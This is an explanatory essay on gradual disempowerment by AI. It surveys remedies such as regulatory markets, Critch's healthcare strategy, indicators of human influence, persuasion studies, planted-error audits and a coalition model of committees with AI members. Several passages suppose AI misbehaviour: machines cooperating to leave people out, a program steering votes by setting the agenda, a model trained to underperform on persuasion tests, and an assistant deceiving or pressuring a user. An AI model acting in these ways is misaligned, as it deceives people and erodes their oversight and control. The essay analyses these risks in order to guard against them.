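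A company could also share control of an AI system among several parties. In the simplest version, the program will not run until several people have entered their passwords. In a stronger version, each of them can shut it down alone. Password holders thus keep some bargaining power. But if hospitals and power stations come to depend on the system, a password holder could threaten to switch it off, so Critch and Krueger would give the power to shut it down alone only to very trustworthy institutions.

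They were also concerned that people might become mentally and physically weaker as machines took over their work. They proposed tracking abilities such as attention span, numeracy, literacy and working memory, so that any decline would be noticed. A ministry of education could do this with existing tests, but it would struggle to show that AI had caused a decline.

In the research-areas post, Critch scored each existing field on how helpful further work in it would be for humanity's survival, and called the scores entirely subjective.

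| Field | What researchers do | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Find ways to hold the makers and users of AI to account | 8 |
| Interpretability | Make an AI system's reasoning understandable to people | 8 |
| Computational social choice | Design algorithms for group decisions, such as voting | 7 |
| Fairness | Constrain systems so that they treat people fairly | 6 |
| Human–robot interaction | Study how people and machines work together | 6 |
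| Side-effect minimisation | Stop systems from causing unintended harm | 4 |
| Agent foundations | Study the basic theory of decisions and agents | 3 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Train several AI systems together by trial and error | 2 |
| Robustness to new situations | Keep systems reliable when conditions change | 1 |
| Preference learning | Teach systems what people want | 1 |

The low score for preference learning surprised many readers, since it is a central part of alignment. Critch expected companies to pay for it anyway, because it helps them make products people want and advertisements people click on. He also thought progress in alignment would bring powerful systems into use sooner and leave governments less time to agree on treaties. His prediction about funding was right, since developers now routinely train their systems on human feedback.

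Critch gave high scores to research that could make a future law practical. If a technique for auditing automated companies is ten years away, the companies can say that an audit requirement is impossible to meet, which is much harder once researchers have published the technique. He expected automated companies to act too fast for human inspectors, so other algorithms would have to check whether the companies were still serving people. He therefore wanted more work on social choice. He also opposed leaving the question to future AI systems, because people who had not worked on it themselves would be unable to judge the answers.

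Daniel Filan, the podcast host who interviewed Christiano, objected that Critch was too ready to welcome any demand for accountability. Established companies often capture their regulators and get rules that favor them over newcomers. Filan wanted researchers to support only legitimate demands. His objection applies to any remedy that gives regulators more power without establishing who will oversee them.

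*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) proposed research on making AI systems better at cooperating. Its lead author, Allan Dafoe, studied AI governance at Oxford, and his co-authors worked at DeepMind and knew multi-agent research well. Critch hoped for more such collaborations. A researcher in this field might train two negotiating systems separately, put them in a game where each can gain by cheating, and look for changes that make them more likely to keep an agreement. Work of this kind has continued, and since 2021 it has had a dedicated funder, the Cooperative AI Foundation.

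Cooperation between machines could also make the Production Web worse. Critch warned that fleets of AI systems might learn to cooperate with each other so well that they gradually left people out, which is one reason he gave multi-agent reinforcement learning only 2 out of 10. A useful experiment on gradual disempowerment would have to include people, or at least test what happens to a slow participant that cannot show its code.

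### Regulators that compete for customers

Clark and Hadfield (2020) offered governments a more definite proposal in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. They thought public agencies were too slow and too poorly funded to keep up with AI. In 2017, the US National Science Foundation's budget was about $6 billion, while Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on research and development. The usual alternative is to let companies regulate themselves, but then voters have no say in the goals of regulation.

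In a regulatory market, the government decides what result it wants and private regulators compete to find ways of achieving it. In Clark and Hadfield's example of commercial drones, the government might set a maximum accident rate, license several private regulators, and require every drone company to hire one. A regulator could then write technical rules, monitor flights, or build software that spots a hacked drone. A later version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), explains that regulators are supposed to compete on price and convenience rather than on safety itself, because each must show that it achieves the government's outcomes to get and keep a licence.

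Critch endorsed the idea as a robust process that would work in people's favour. If one private regulator fell behind the technology, another could take its customers, and the government would not have to work out every technical detail.

The main danger of hybrid regulation is that companies pay their own regulators and may prefer lenient ones. Clark and Hadfield cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX as warnings. They are more hopeful about the private bodies that certify medical devices and the approved regulators of British legal services. Hybrid regulation therefore has a mixed record outside AI. Clark and Hadfield suggest that AI companies could adopt it voluntarily before a government runs a pilot.

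*Both eyes open* (2023) models the scheme as a game between AI companies and private regulators. It assumes that a government is strong enough to make every company work with at least one regulator before releasing advanced AI. That assumption is reasonable for a country regulating drones today, but governments in the Production Web can no longer enforce such a rule, so the scheme would have to start early. It would also have to start in several large economies at once, or companies could move elsewhere.

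A government would also need to define the outcome in terms a regulator can measure. Accident rates are easy to measure. For human influence, the government might require that people make the final decision in 90% of dismissals. A private regulator working for the company could meet that target by hiring clerks to approve whatever the software recommends. The proposal is close to usable for ordinary safety problems, but it still lacks a good measure of success for gradual disempowerment.

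### Critch's turn to healthcare

Critch stopped relying mainly on research. According to Foresight Institute's *Andrew Critch*, a profile in his own words, he has worked full-time since spring 2022 as chief executive of Encultured AI, which now does business as HealthcareAgents. He also spends about a day a week on research at Berkeley. He explained why he moved into healthtech in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024).

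In that essay, Critch puts the chance that humanity will die out because of AI at about 85%. About 35 percentage points come from losing control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. The other 50 come from a slower process in which people survive those first systems but gradually hand the economy over to machines, mostly between 2030 and 2040. These figures are his personal judgements, based on years of private forecasting, not a model.

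He thinks obedient AI would not prevent the slower process, because some people would knowingly let it happen. He expects 1% to 10% of humanity to tolerate an economy that replaces people with machines, an attitude he calls "successionism". He estimates that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, already share it. He bases this estimate on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, who may not be typical.

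Critch proposes that humanity permanently protect, worldwide, the industries that serve people and have no use for machines as customers. His main examples are healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. A hospital company has no business without living patients, so it has a commercial reason to lobby for policies that keep people alive and well. Critch calls this regulatory capture on behalf of humanity. He also wants these industries to gain enough from AI over the next few years to keep pace with the machine economy.

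Critch's own company does much more modest work. On the Alignment Forum, where the essay appeared as *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI*, he explained that a patient can hire the company to collect their medical records, research a health question and prepare good questions for a doctor's appointment. The patient can then have the data deleted.

One reader asked how people could keep regulators on their side if they had no economic, political or military power. Critch answered that they couldn't, and that people must, almost by definition, keep some power to survive. He sees healthcare as an industry where people still have power as the final customers. Another reader argued that machine industries can grow so much faster that anything specific to humans would soon be tiny by comparison. A third pointed out that most economic and political power belongs to people who strongly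 oppose human extinction. These people may need better evidence of where the economy is heading more than another lobby.

Patients also have to be able to pay. If they lose their wages, a government or insurer will have to pay for them, and the company will then need to please that payer most. The plan also doesn't protect people's jobs, since a clinic run entirely by software would still belong to an industry that serves humans. It might preserve a worthwhile commercial interest in keeping people healthy, but healthy people can still have very little say in how things are run.

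### Grading the remedies

The grades below are for using each remedy against gradual disempowerment. Some have a better record against other problems.

| Remedy | Who acts, and first step | What shows it done | Cost and evasion | If others do not follow | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give all actors strong preferences against marginalising people | AI developers could train for it; nobody can do the same for owners | No agreed test | Owners may choose less scrupulous systems | Fails if such systems win | Only an aim |
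| Lower competitive pressure | A government, with no stated first step | Nobody has defined a tolerable level | Higher prices; firms move abroad | Foreign firms take the market | Only an aim |
| Human-compatible equilibria | Researchers test programs against models of people | Published proofs and experiments | Cheap; the models may not match real people | Research still useful | Needs research first |
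| Register and audit large AI developers | A regulator sets a computing threshold | A public register and audit reports | Developers stop just below the threshold | Works at home; developers may move | Ready to adopt |
| Share control of an AI system | A company requires several passwords | An observed shutdown drill | Delays; threats to shut it down | Works for one system, but slows its owner | Ready to adopt |
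| Track human abilities | A ministry repeats standard tests | Published results | Cheap; schools may teach to the test | Works in one country | Ready to adopt |
| Social choice and accountability methods | Computer scientists build prototypes | An outsider can run and check them | Companies may adopt them only for show | Research still useful; adoption needs a law | Needs research first |
| Cooperative AI | Researchers test bargaining between systems and people | Bargains hold in new games | Machines may cooperate against people | Needs partners that cooperate too | Needs research first |
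| Regulatory markets | A government sets an outcome and licenses regulators | Results meet the outcome | Fees; companies pick lenient regulators | Companies may move | Needs research first |
| Build businesses that serve people | Entrepreneurs start one | Paying customers | Ordinary business risk | Works for its customers | In use |
| Protect such industries permanently and worldwide | "Humanity", with no stated first step | Unclear | Slower growth; other industries lobby against it | Machine industries outgrow them | Only an aim |

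Regulatory markets would be ready to use for preventing drone accidents, because a government can count crashes. They get a lower grade here because nobody has defined an outcome for human influence that a company could not easily fake. The two entries for Critch's healthcare strategy differ widely because a company can help patients this year without getting any closer to a worldwide agreement.

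## Choosing indicators of human influence over the economy, the state and culture

A government would need a way to measure human influence before it could set up a regulatory market for it. Measurement is also the first of the four groups of remedies that Kulveit and colleagues proposed in 2025. It looks like the easiest to start on, since a statistics office can collect data without banning or taxing anything. A few of the indicators they suggest are already published quarterly. Others would need data that companies keep private, or definitions that don't exist yet. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, wrote that there were no widely accepted metrics for tracking the loss of human influence.

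### Income, spending and business decisions

The most familiar indicator is labour's share of national output, which Kulveit and colleagues put at about 60% for the United States. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a quarterly figure for businesses outside farming, which was about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The gap between the two figures doesn't show a decline, because they cover different parts of the economy and treat the self-employed differently. Anyone using this indicator should therefore use one series throughout.

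A fall in the labour share is hard to interpret even within one series. The Bureau's figure was above 60% in 2000, and most of the drop since then came before 2015, when AI could do very little office work. Economists have blamed the drop on foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of very large firms. If AI began to replace workers quickly, the labour share would probably fall faster, but the figure alone would not show that AI was the reason.

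Consumer spending was about 68% of GDP in 2025, close to the 2025 paper's baseline of 70%. The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes the figure with its quarterly GDP data. The share might stay high long after people had lost their bargaining power. If a government replaced everyone's wages with a state payment of the same size, households would buy the same groceries and the share would not change.

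Kulveit and colleagues also suggest separating AI's share of GDP from the shares of labour and capital, which standard national accounts don't do. If Hammer Co. replaces a planner who earned $80,000 a year with software that costs $2,000, the software does all of the planner's work, but its maker receives only $2,000. The other $78,000 becomes profit for Hammer Co. or lower prices for its customers. If statisticians count what firms pay for AI, cheap AI will look unimportant however much work it does. Counting what AI contributes would require dividing the value of every jointly written report between a person and a program, and there is no accepted method for that.

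Companies could work out from their own approval records what fraction of their major decisions AI makes, but there is no national figure. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI at all, which is a much easier question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a survey of forecasts, gives a rough idea of scale. Its median expert expected AI to assist in 18% of American work hours by 2030, about four times the 2025 level. But assistance ranges from checking spelling to choosing whom to dismiss. A regulator would have to list the decisions that count as major and define when AI has made one. If software ranks three sites for a new factory and the board picks the top one, people could reasonably disagree about whether the software or the board made the decision.

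There is no official total for unsupervised AI spending, but banks and card networks hold the data on it. Visa and Mastercard both announced systems in 2025 for purchases by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, so the networks may be able to tell these purchases from other purchases. To produce a total, a network would also have to record whether a person approved each purchase, and approval can mean choosing a particular printer or telling an agent in January to keep the office supplied all year.

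### Content and companionship

For culture, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much widely consumed content is made by AI. Platforms hold these figures, and a few publish them. The music service Deezer reported in November 2025 that fully AI-made tracks made up about a third of new uploads but only about 0.5% of listening. Listening is the better measure, and counting uploads would overstate AI's influence on music. Other platforms could publish listening figures too, but they would need a reliable way to recognise AI-made work and a rule for songs where a person wrote the words and AI sang them.

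Surveys can easily count relationships between people and AI. The expert panel's median forecast was that 15% of American adults would use AI for companionship daily by 2030, about 2.5 times the 2025 level (implying roughly 6%). But this count doesn't distinguish a widower who chats for five minutes over breakfast from a teenager who has stopped seeing friends.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the 2025 paper, suggested watching the rate of sexually transmitted diseases, but ran into a similar problem. A steep fall might mean that people had withdrawn from each other into virtual worlds, but it might also mean that public health had improved, or that people had found relationships in those worlds that they valued more. He concluded that the obvious measures "cut both ways".

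### Tests of persuasion

Researchers have studied another proposed indicator, how well AI persuades people, much more. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes.

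| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | about 13 points |

The debaters chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but they did not improve by a statistically significant amount. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed, which reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and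 people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence, although the canvassers' firm had collected money for that charity for years.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations about policy. AI's persuasive effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

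Everyone in those experiments had agreed to a conversation in which somebody tried to change their mind. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks and randomly assigned them to three groups. In the first group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second group had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation. The quiet argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 21 points for the open conversation.

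The two studies are consistent if influence depends on exposure as well as skill. An AI system that moves each listener by 13 points but reaches one person in a hundred shifts average opinion by 0.13 points, while a system that moves each listener by 2 points but reaches half the population shifts it by 1 point. Persuasion tests therefore need to be paired with figures on how many people have such conversations and how often, which chatbot companies could estimate from their logs. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power shown in studies has not led to persuasion in the real world.

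As an indicator, though, the test has some practical advantages, because other researchers can repeat it and use it to compare systems. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than ordinary campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Researchers should also measure behaviour as well as attitudes, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which effects on the two were uncorrelated. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both and found sizeable effects on political behaviour.

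These results don't show who gains from the persuasion. A small charity might use it to compete with a rich one. Hackenburg and colleagues also consider a future where both sides of every argument have the best AI, and influence passes to the companies that decide which positions their models can be used to argue for. Scores on a persuasion test would be the same in both cases.

### Laws, courts and security

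Anyone can measure how complicated laws are, because the texts are public. American federal regulations run to more than 180,000 pages. At two minutes a page, reading them once would take about 6,000 hours, or three working years, so people needed specialists to understand the law long before AI. If legislators began to rely on AI to draft and interpret laws, the page count might rise until even specialists couldn't follow the law. But AI can also explain existing rules to people who can't afford a lawyer, and the page count wouldn't reflect that gain.

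Ministries, courts and armies hold the records of their own AI use. American federal agencies must publish lists of their uses, and in 2024 they reported more than 1,700. A translation tool and a system that selects people for tax audits each count as one use. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, so the public record is least complete for security, where a state's dependence on human soldiers and police officers matters most. There is no comparable national list for the courts.

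A government may also be the wrong body to measure human influence. Raymond Douglas, another co-author of the 2025 paper, pointed out in *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (2025) that governments might themselves have an incentive to reduce that influence. An audit office that answers to parliament would probably be safer than a ministry.

Kulveit and colleagues also want to know whether democratic procedures still change what governments do. Metaculus's *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* partly measures this. Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, built the index with Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists. Bright Line Watch chose 39 indicators in six areas, including fair elections and civil liberties. For example, forecasters estimate whether a judge will refer officials for prosecution for contempt of court. The index helps to show whether explicit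 alignment still works, but a government can ignore judges for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Attempts at an index

Some of the 2025 authors have tried to combine such measures. In August 2025, Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that Jan Kulveit, Deger Turan (Metaculus's chief executive) and others were working on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. They wanted concrete questions on which experts and skilled forecasters could give probabilities, so that someone could disagree with the paper without writing another. The hard part was defining what it means for a group of people to want something and be unable to get it.

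By July 2026, the index had not appeared on Metaculus's own list, which had three indexes, one each on the spread of AI, readiness for artificial general intelligence and threats to American democracy. Turan's work on jobs has progressed further. In a 2026 episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws*, he presented findings from a collection of labour forecasts, including a possible fall in overall American employment by 2035.

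Forecasts on such questions can come from very few people. The question *What percentage of business leaders will describe their deployment of AI as "mature" in 2029?* (2025), from the site's AI Diffusion community, had an estimate of 75.4% from three forecasters. Even a perfect forecast would only predict how executives will describe their companies' use of AI.

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes an index of the power that universities, the public, technology companies and governments have over one another in matters of AI. For each of the twelve one-way relationships between these groups, the index would describe the resources one group has, how it can use them, which of the other group's actions it can affect and by how much, and what both groups lose as a result. For example, a technology company can fund university research, which may change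 what the university studies. Experts from all four groups would choose the indicators by answering anonymous questionnaires, reading a summary of everyone's answers and answering again until the answers changed little between rounds.

Kim and colleagues have a framework but no measurements. Their paper concentrates on the first of ten steps in a standard handbook for building an index. The finished index could be useful against the concentration of power in a few companies, but it would be less useful against gradual disempowerment because they define power as a relation among human actors. If all four groups handed their decisions to AI at the same pace, the index might hardly change.

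For its Economic Index, Anthropic already sorts conversations with Claude by the kind of work involved and by whether the user works through the task with the AI or hands it over. In the first report, from February 2025, users worked with the AI in 57% of cases and handed the task over in 43%. Duvenaud likes this project and wants more companies to do the same, since he thinks AI companies can monitor the problem even if they cannot solve it alone. But each company sees only its own customers, and usually can't see what they do with an answer. Anthropic researchers have also searched 1.5 million conversations for signs that AI was weakening people's judgement, as NDTV reported in *What Mrinak Sharma Was Working On Before Quitting Anthropic* (2026).

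### Does AI help people decide, or replace them?

The main objection to most of these indicators, made in the short post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, is that figures on AI adoption do not separate uses that give people more power from uses that take it away. If every programmer lets AI write all their code, they may have lost control of their work, or they may be building things they could never have built before. Kulveit and colleagues had also noticed this problem and asked for research on how to distinguish AI that augments human influence from AI that displaces it.

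What people can do with a tool depends on whether they can predict and steer what it does, and adoption figures don't measure this. One reader of the post compared AI to a piano, which gives a composer far more power than a voice alone. A program that lets the composer set every point of a sound wave can produce any sound, but it is much harder to make music with. The post has a similar example of a remote control for the whole universe with no labels on the buttons.

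Suppose two benefits offices, North and South, each decide 10,000 claims a year, and AI drafts 80% of the decisions in both, so their adoption rates are the same. Staff in North reverse 8% of the AI's drafts, or 640 a year, while staff in South reverse 0.1%, or 8 a year. Staff in North still seem to be making the decisions, while those in South seem to approve whatever the AI drafts.

That may be wrong. South might have better software, or simpler claims. Its staff might have spent months agreeing the rules with the software's designers, so the drafts already reflect their judgement. North's staff might be reversing good drafts out of habit or prejudice.

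The post suggests testing this by sending staff some cases they ought to reject and seeing whether they do. The inspector could slip 100 faulty drafts into each office's files. Suppose North's staff catch 60 of them. If they catch real errors at the same rate, their 640 reversals imply about 1,067 real errors (640 ÷ 0.6), of which 427 got through. The table compares this with two possible results for South.

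| | North | South, if staff are attentive | South, if staff are not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts reversed | 640 | 8 | 8 |
| Planted errors caught | 60% | 95% | 5% |
| Implied real errors | 1,067 | 8 | 160 |
| Real errors that got through | 427 | 0 or 1 | 152 |

The same reversal rate of 0.1% is therefore consistent with excellent supervision and with almost none. Even the inattentive version of South makes fewer mistakes than North because its software is much better, and a claimant might sensibly prefer it. But its staff have very little influence over what happens, and they probably wouldn't notice if the software got worse or somebody changed its instructions.

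The calculation assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones and that staff reverse only bad drafts. Another reader of the post pointed out that planted cases mostly test for failures that somebody has already thought of. Staff may also see a problem and keep quiet for fear of liability, or report it to a manager who takes months to act. The post recommends interviews alongside the numbers, which might reveal some of this silence and delay.

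Measuring changes over time would also help. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (Homeland Security News Wire, 2026), Benjamin Boudreaux of the research institute RAND suggested tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. If South's reversal rate fell from 8% to 0.1% while the time per claim fell from ten minutes to twenty seconds, an inspector would have good reason to worry. If staff still had ten minutes, better software would be a more likely explanation for the lower reversal rate.

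### What happens when people aim at the indicator

Every indicator in this first group of 2025 remedies is a proxy for human influence, so Christiano's 2019 warning about proxies applies to these remedies too.

If a ministry told South to reverse at least 5% of drafts, staff could change a few words in 400 letters and call each one a reversal. The software's supplier could make the drafts slightly worse to give staff easy corrections. Both offices would then meet the target without anyone gaining influence over a claim. A developer could also train a model to produce weak arguments whenever a conversation resembled a persuasion test.

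People also have financial reasons to distort these indicators. Owners of small American companies already take part of their pay as profit to avoid payroll tax, which lowers the measured labour share. Duvenaud expects much bigger fights over measurement in future, because the measures people care about most will be the ones worth manipulating. He imagines a society that tries to keep at least 10% of GDP in human hands. Mixtures of human and machine would then claim to be human, and if that claim were accepted, the indicator could look excellent while nearly all the money went to machines.

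People have little reason to game an indicator until a tax or a ban depends on it, but an indicator that triggers nothing does little good. Douglas lists this problem among the open research questions, along with how to choose a balanced set of indicators and how to allow for important things that nobody can measure. He wrote that this was the project he most wished he could do himself, and that he was making no effort to do it.

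An audit office could prevent some of the gaming by planting its test cases without warning, changing them every year, and using several measures that are hard to fake all at once. To fool an inspector who checks reversals, time per claim and planted errors, the office being inspected would have to give its staff enough time and get them to catch the errors, which is most of what the inspector wanted. This works for as long as people can recognise errors, but Christiano's deeper worry was about a time when they no longer can.

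### Grading the indicators

The grades are for producing each figure. For most of them, nobody has yet decided what should happen if the figure gets worse.

| Indicator | Who acts, and first step | What shows it done | Cost and evasion | If others do not follow | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour and consumption shares | Statistics offices publish them | Quarterly figures | Cheap; owners relabel their income | Works in one country | In use |
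| AI share of GDP | A statistics office tests ways to divide joint work | A published method that others can repeat | Moderate; cheap AI hardly shows | Works in one country | Needs research first |
| Major corporate decisions made by AI | A regulator drafts a definition and tries it in a few firms | Firms' records match an auditor's sample | Firms resist; a person signs for form's sake | Firms may move | Needs research first |
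| Unsupervised AI spending | Card networks mark purchases by agents | A published total | Cheap; agents use ordinary cards | Each network can count its own | Ready to adopt |
| AI-made share of what people watch and hear | Platforms count views and plays | An outsider checks a sample | Detection costs; uploaders hide their use of AI | Works for one platform | Ready to adopt |
| Relationships with AI | A statistics office adds survey questions | Published answers | Cheap; people may be embarrassed to answer | Works in one country | Ready to adopt |
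| Persuasion tests | Universities and public institutes run them | Published experiments | Thousands of paid participants; models may behave differently in tests | Works for any model they can use | In use |
| Complexity of laws | A parliamentary library counts pages and tests readers | Others repeat the count | Cheap; drafters move detail into other documents | Works in one country | Ready to adopt |
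| AI in public bodies | Agencies list their uses | A public list | Cheap; vague entries, and exemptions for security | Works in one country | In use, for civilian agencies |
| Reversal rates with planted errors | An audit office plants faulty drafts | A report on how many staff caught | Staff time; staff learn to spot the tests | Works in one office | Ready to adopt |
| Figures from AI companies' own logs | A company sorts its conversations | Published reports | Cheap; the company chooses the categories | Covers only its customers | In use |
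| A combined index of disempowerment or AI power | Experts agree on definitions | Published values | Years of work; one number hides a lot | One team can publish it | Needs research first |

Planting errors gets the same grade as counting pages of law, but it is a much better choice for an organisation that wants to start this year. A single office can do it with a few dozen invented files, and it comes closest to showing whether people could still change a decision if they wanted to.

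## Measuring who decides: a formal model and a study of AI conversations

Moon and Boudreaux built a mathematical model of groups that decide together, to work out who would win if people and AI systems wanted different things. Planted errors don't show this, because they test only whether the staff of one office can still correct a mistake. Some people hand over their judgement in private, before any group meets. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched real conversations with an AI assistant for signs of this.

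### Counting the groups that can win

Moon and Boudreaux use social choice theory, the study of how electorates, committees and expert panels can reach collective decisions from their members' individual views (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*). A coalition is any set of members, and it is decisive if they can get whatever they all prefer, no matter what the others want. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

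Suppose a city has a planning committee of five people who decide by majority. Any three who agree will win, so each of the ten possible sets of three is a minimal coalition. Now suppose the city gives seats to AI systems. If the committee has *h* people and *a* AI members, and a decision needs *q* votes, the number of minimal coalitions with exactly *j* people is C(*h*, *j*) × C(*a*, *q* − *j*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members from *n*.

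| AI members | People only | Mixed | AI only | Average number of people in a minimal coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.0 |

With two AI members, every minimal coalition contains at least one person, and the three people can pass or block anything if they agree. With three AI members and two people, the AI members can decide alone. If they vote together, the people have no bargaining power, because withholding their votes changes nothing.

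Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics. A clerk could calculate a simple version of each for this committee.

- Distribution of decisive coalitions: divide the number of winning groups made up only of AI members by the number of all winning groups. There are 16 winning groups if groups of four and five count too, so the result is 0 with two AI members, 1/16 with three, 5/16 with four and 1 with five.
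- Minimal coalition size: count the fewest members who can decide. Here it is always *q*, or three.
- Composition of minimal coalitions: calculate the average share of people in them, which here is *h* ÷ (*h* + *a*).

Each seat that goes to an AI member lowers the average share of people by 20 percentage points, but the power to decide passes to the AI members all at once, with the third seat. A city that tracked only the share of human seats would not see that the third seat mattered more than the others.

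The voting rule matters as much as who holds the seats. If the city required four votes out of five, two people could still block three AI members, although they could no longer pass anything by themselves. The rule would also cause more deadlock.

### Three ways to lose, and an end state

According to Moon and Boudreaux, AI can reduce people's collective influence in three ways. The city might use automation to remove people from the decision. For example, replacing the committee with one officer who runs a program would cut the minimal coalition from three members to one. The city might also give AI systems votes, as in the table. Or it might let AI choose the options that the committee sees, which Moon and Boudreaux call agenda control.

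Their model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That coalition could be one person, so the end state covers rule by one human as well as rule by machines. *Impossibility in Belief Merging*, a 2016 paper on combining the beliefs of several agents, uses the standard term "dictator" for the only member of such a coalition.

However, people can lose all their influence long before the end state. A committee of five AI members who vote separately has ten minimal coalitions, so it is far from the end state, but no person has a vote. Anyone using the model to warn of disempowerment should therefore first check who is in the coalitions.

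In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, a RAND interview, Boudreaux explained why the loss might be irreversible. The AI systems would have to choose to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated. These are reasonable predictions about institutions, but they don't follow from counting coalitions. The city council could replace the AI members of its planning committee next year if people still controlled the council. A monitor would therefore also need to check whoever appoints the committee.

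### How an AI system can win without a vote

Counting coalitions does not measure control over the agenda. Suppose developers send the city twenty plans for an empty site, a program picks three, and five people vote on those three. All ten minimal coalitions consist only of people, so the committee gets a perfect score. But if the program left out a library that all five would have preferred, they cannot vote for it and may never learn that anyone proposed it.

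The program could also steer the result without leaving anything out. Suppose the three plans are for homes, a park and a car park. The committee compares two plans, then compares the winner with the third.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Homes | Park | Car park |
| Two | Park | Car park | Homes |
| One | Car park | Homes | Park |

Homes beat the park by 3 votes to 2, the park beats the car park by 4 to 1, and the car park beats homes by 3 to 2. The plan that enters last therefore wins. If the program sets the order and can predict how the members will vote, it can produce any of the three results, even though only people vote and all of them vote honestly. Condorcet, one of the founders of social choice theory, described such cycles in the 18th century.

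To check for this, the city clerk could draw a few rejected plans at random each month and ask the committee members to compare them with the winning plan. If they often preferred a rejected plan, the program would be making choices that the committee would not have made. The clerk could also set the voting order at random.

Another weakness of the count is that it treats every member as independent. Suppose the two AI members run on the same model and always vote together, while each of the three people is equally likely to vote either way. The AI members lose only if all three people oppose them, which happens one time in eight, so they are on the winning side in 87.5% of votes, even though every winning group still includes a person.

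New AI members may also change how the people vote. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), researchers varied the share of AI agents in groups that had to agree on a description. People were less willing to adopt wording from partners they took to be AI, but this reluctance weakened when AI agents made up a large share of the group.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) proposes a rival measure, the Collective Autonomy Index, which accounts for who can influence whom. To calculate it, an analyst multiplies each AI system's autonomy score by its number of outgoing links to other members, divides by the largest number of links any AI system has, and averages the results. The index therefore gives weight to an adviser with no vote. But if every AI member has an autonomy score of 0.8 and the same number of links, the index is 0.8 whether the committee has one AI member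 or three, so it would not show when the AI members gain a majority.

### What an agency could do with the model next month

A city or ministry could list the bodies that make its binding decisions and record who votes in each, how many votes a proposal needs, and who prepares the options. An auditor could check the list against the minutes. Moon and Boudreaux recommend repeating such a count over time, because no single change is likely to look alarming.

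Few committees give software a formal vote, so looking for members who vote as an AI system advises would be more useful than counting official AI seats. If three of the five people on the planning committee put every plan to the same assistant and always follow its recommendation, the committee works much like the one with three AI members. The clerk could check for this by asking members to write down their views before they consult the assistant.

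Moon and Boudreaux also advise organisations to check whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to. An office could switch off its AI tools for a day and see how much of the work the staff could still do. Acting on Christiano's idea of depending less on brittle machines would require this kind of drill.

Their other proposals will take longer. They suggest a minimum level of human participation in high-stakes decisions, and they want the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to treat the make-up of coalitions as a measurable AI risk. They also want researchers to test how each new AI model affects human decision-making, as developers already test whether models can help with cyberattacks. In June 2026, Boudreaux said he and his colleagues were still developing these "agency audits".

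### What people hand over in conversation

*Who's in Charge?* has four authors. Two worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper studies what it calls situational disempowerment, in which a person holds false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their own values.

For example, a resident might be deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince her that the forest is only scrub, or pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife, against her own values. It could also write a public comment for her that misstates her opinion.

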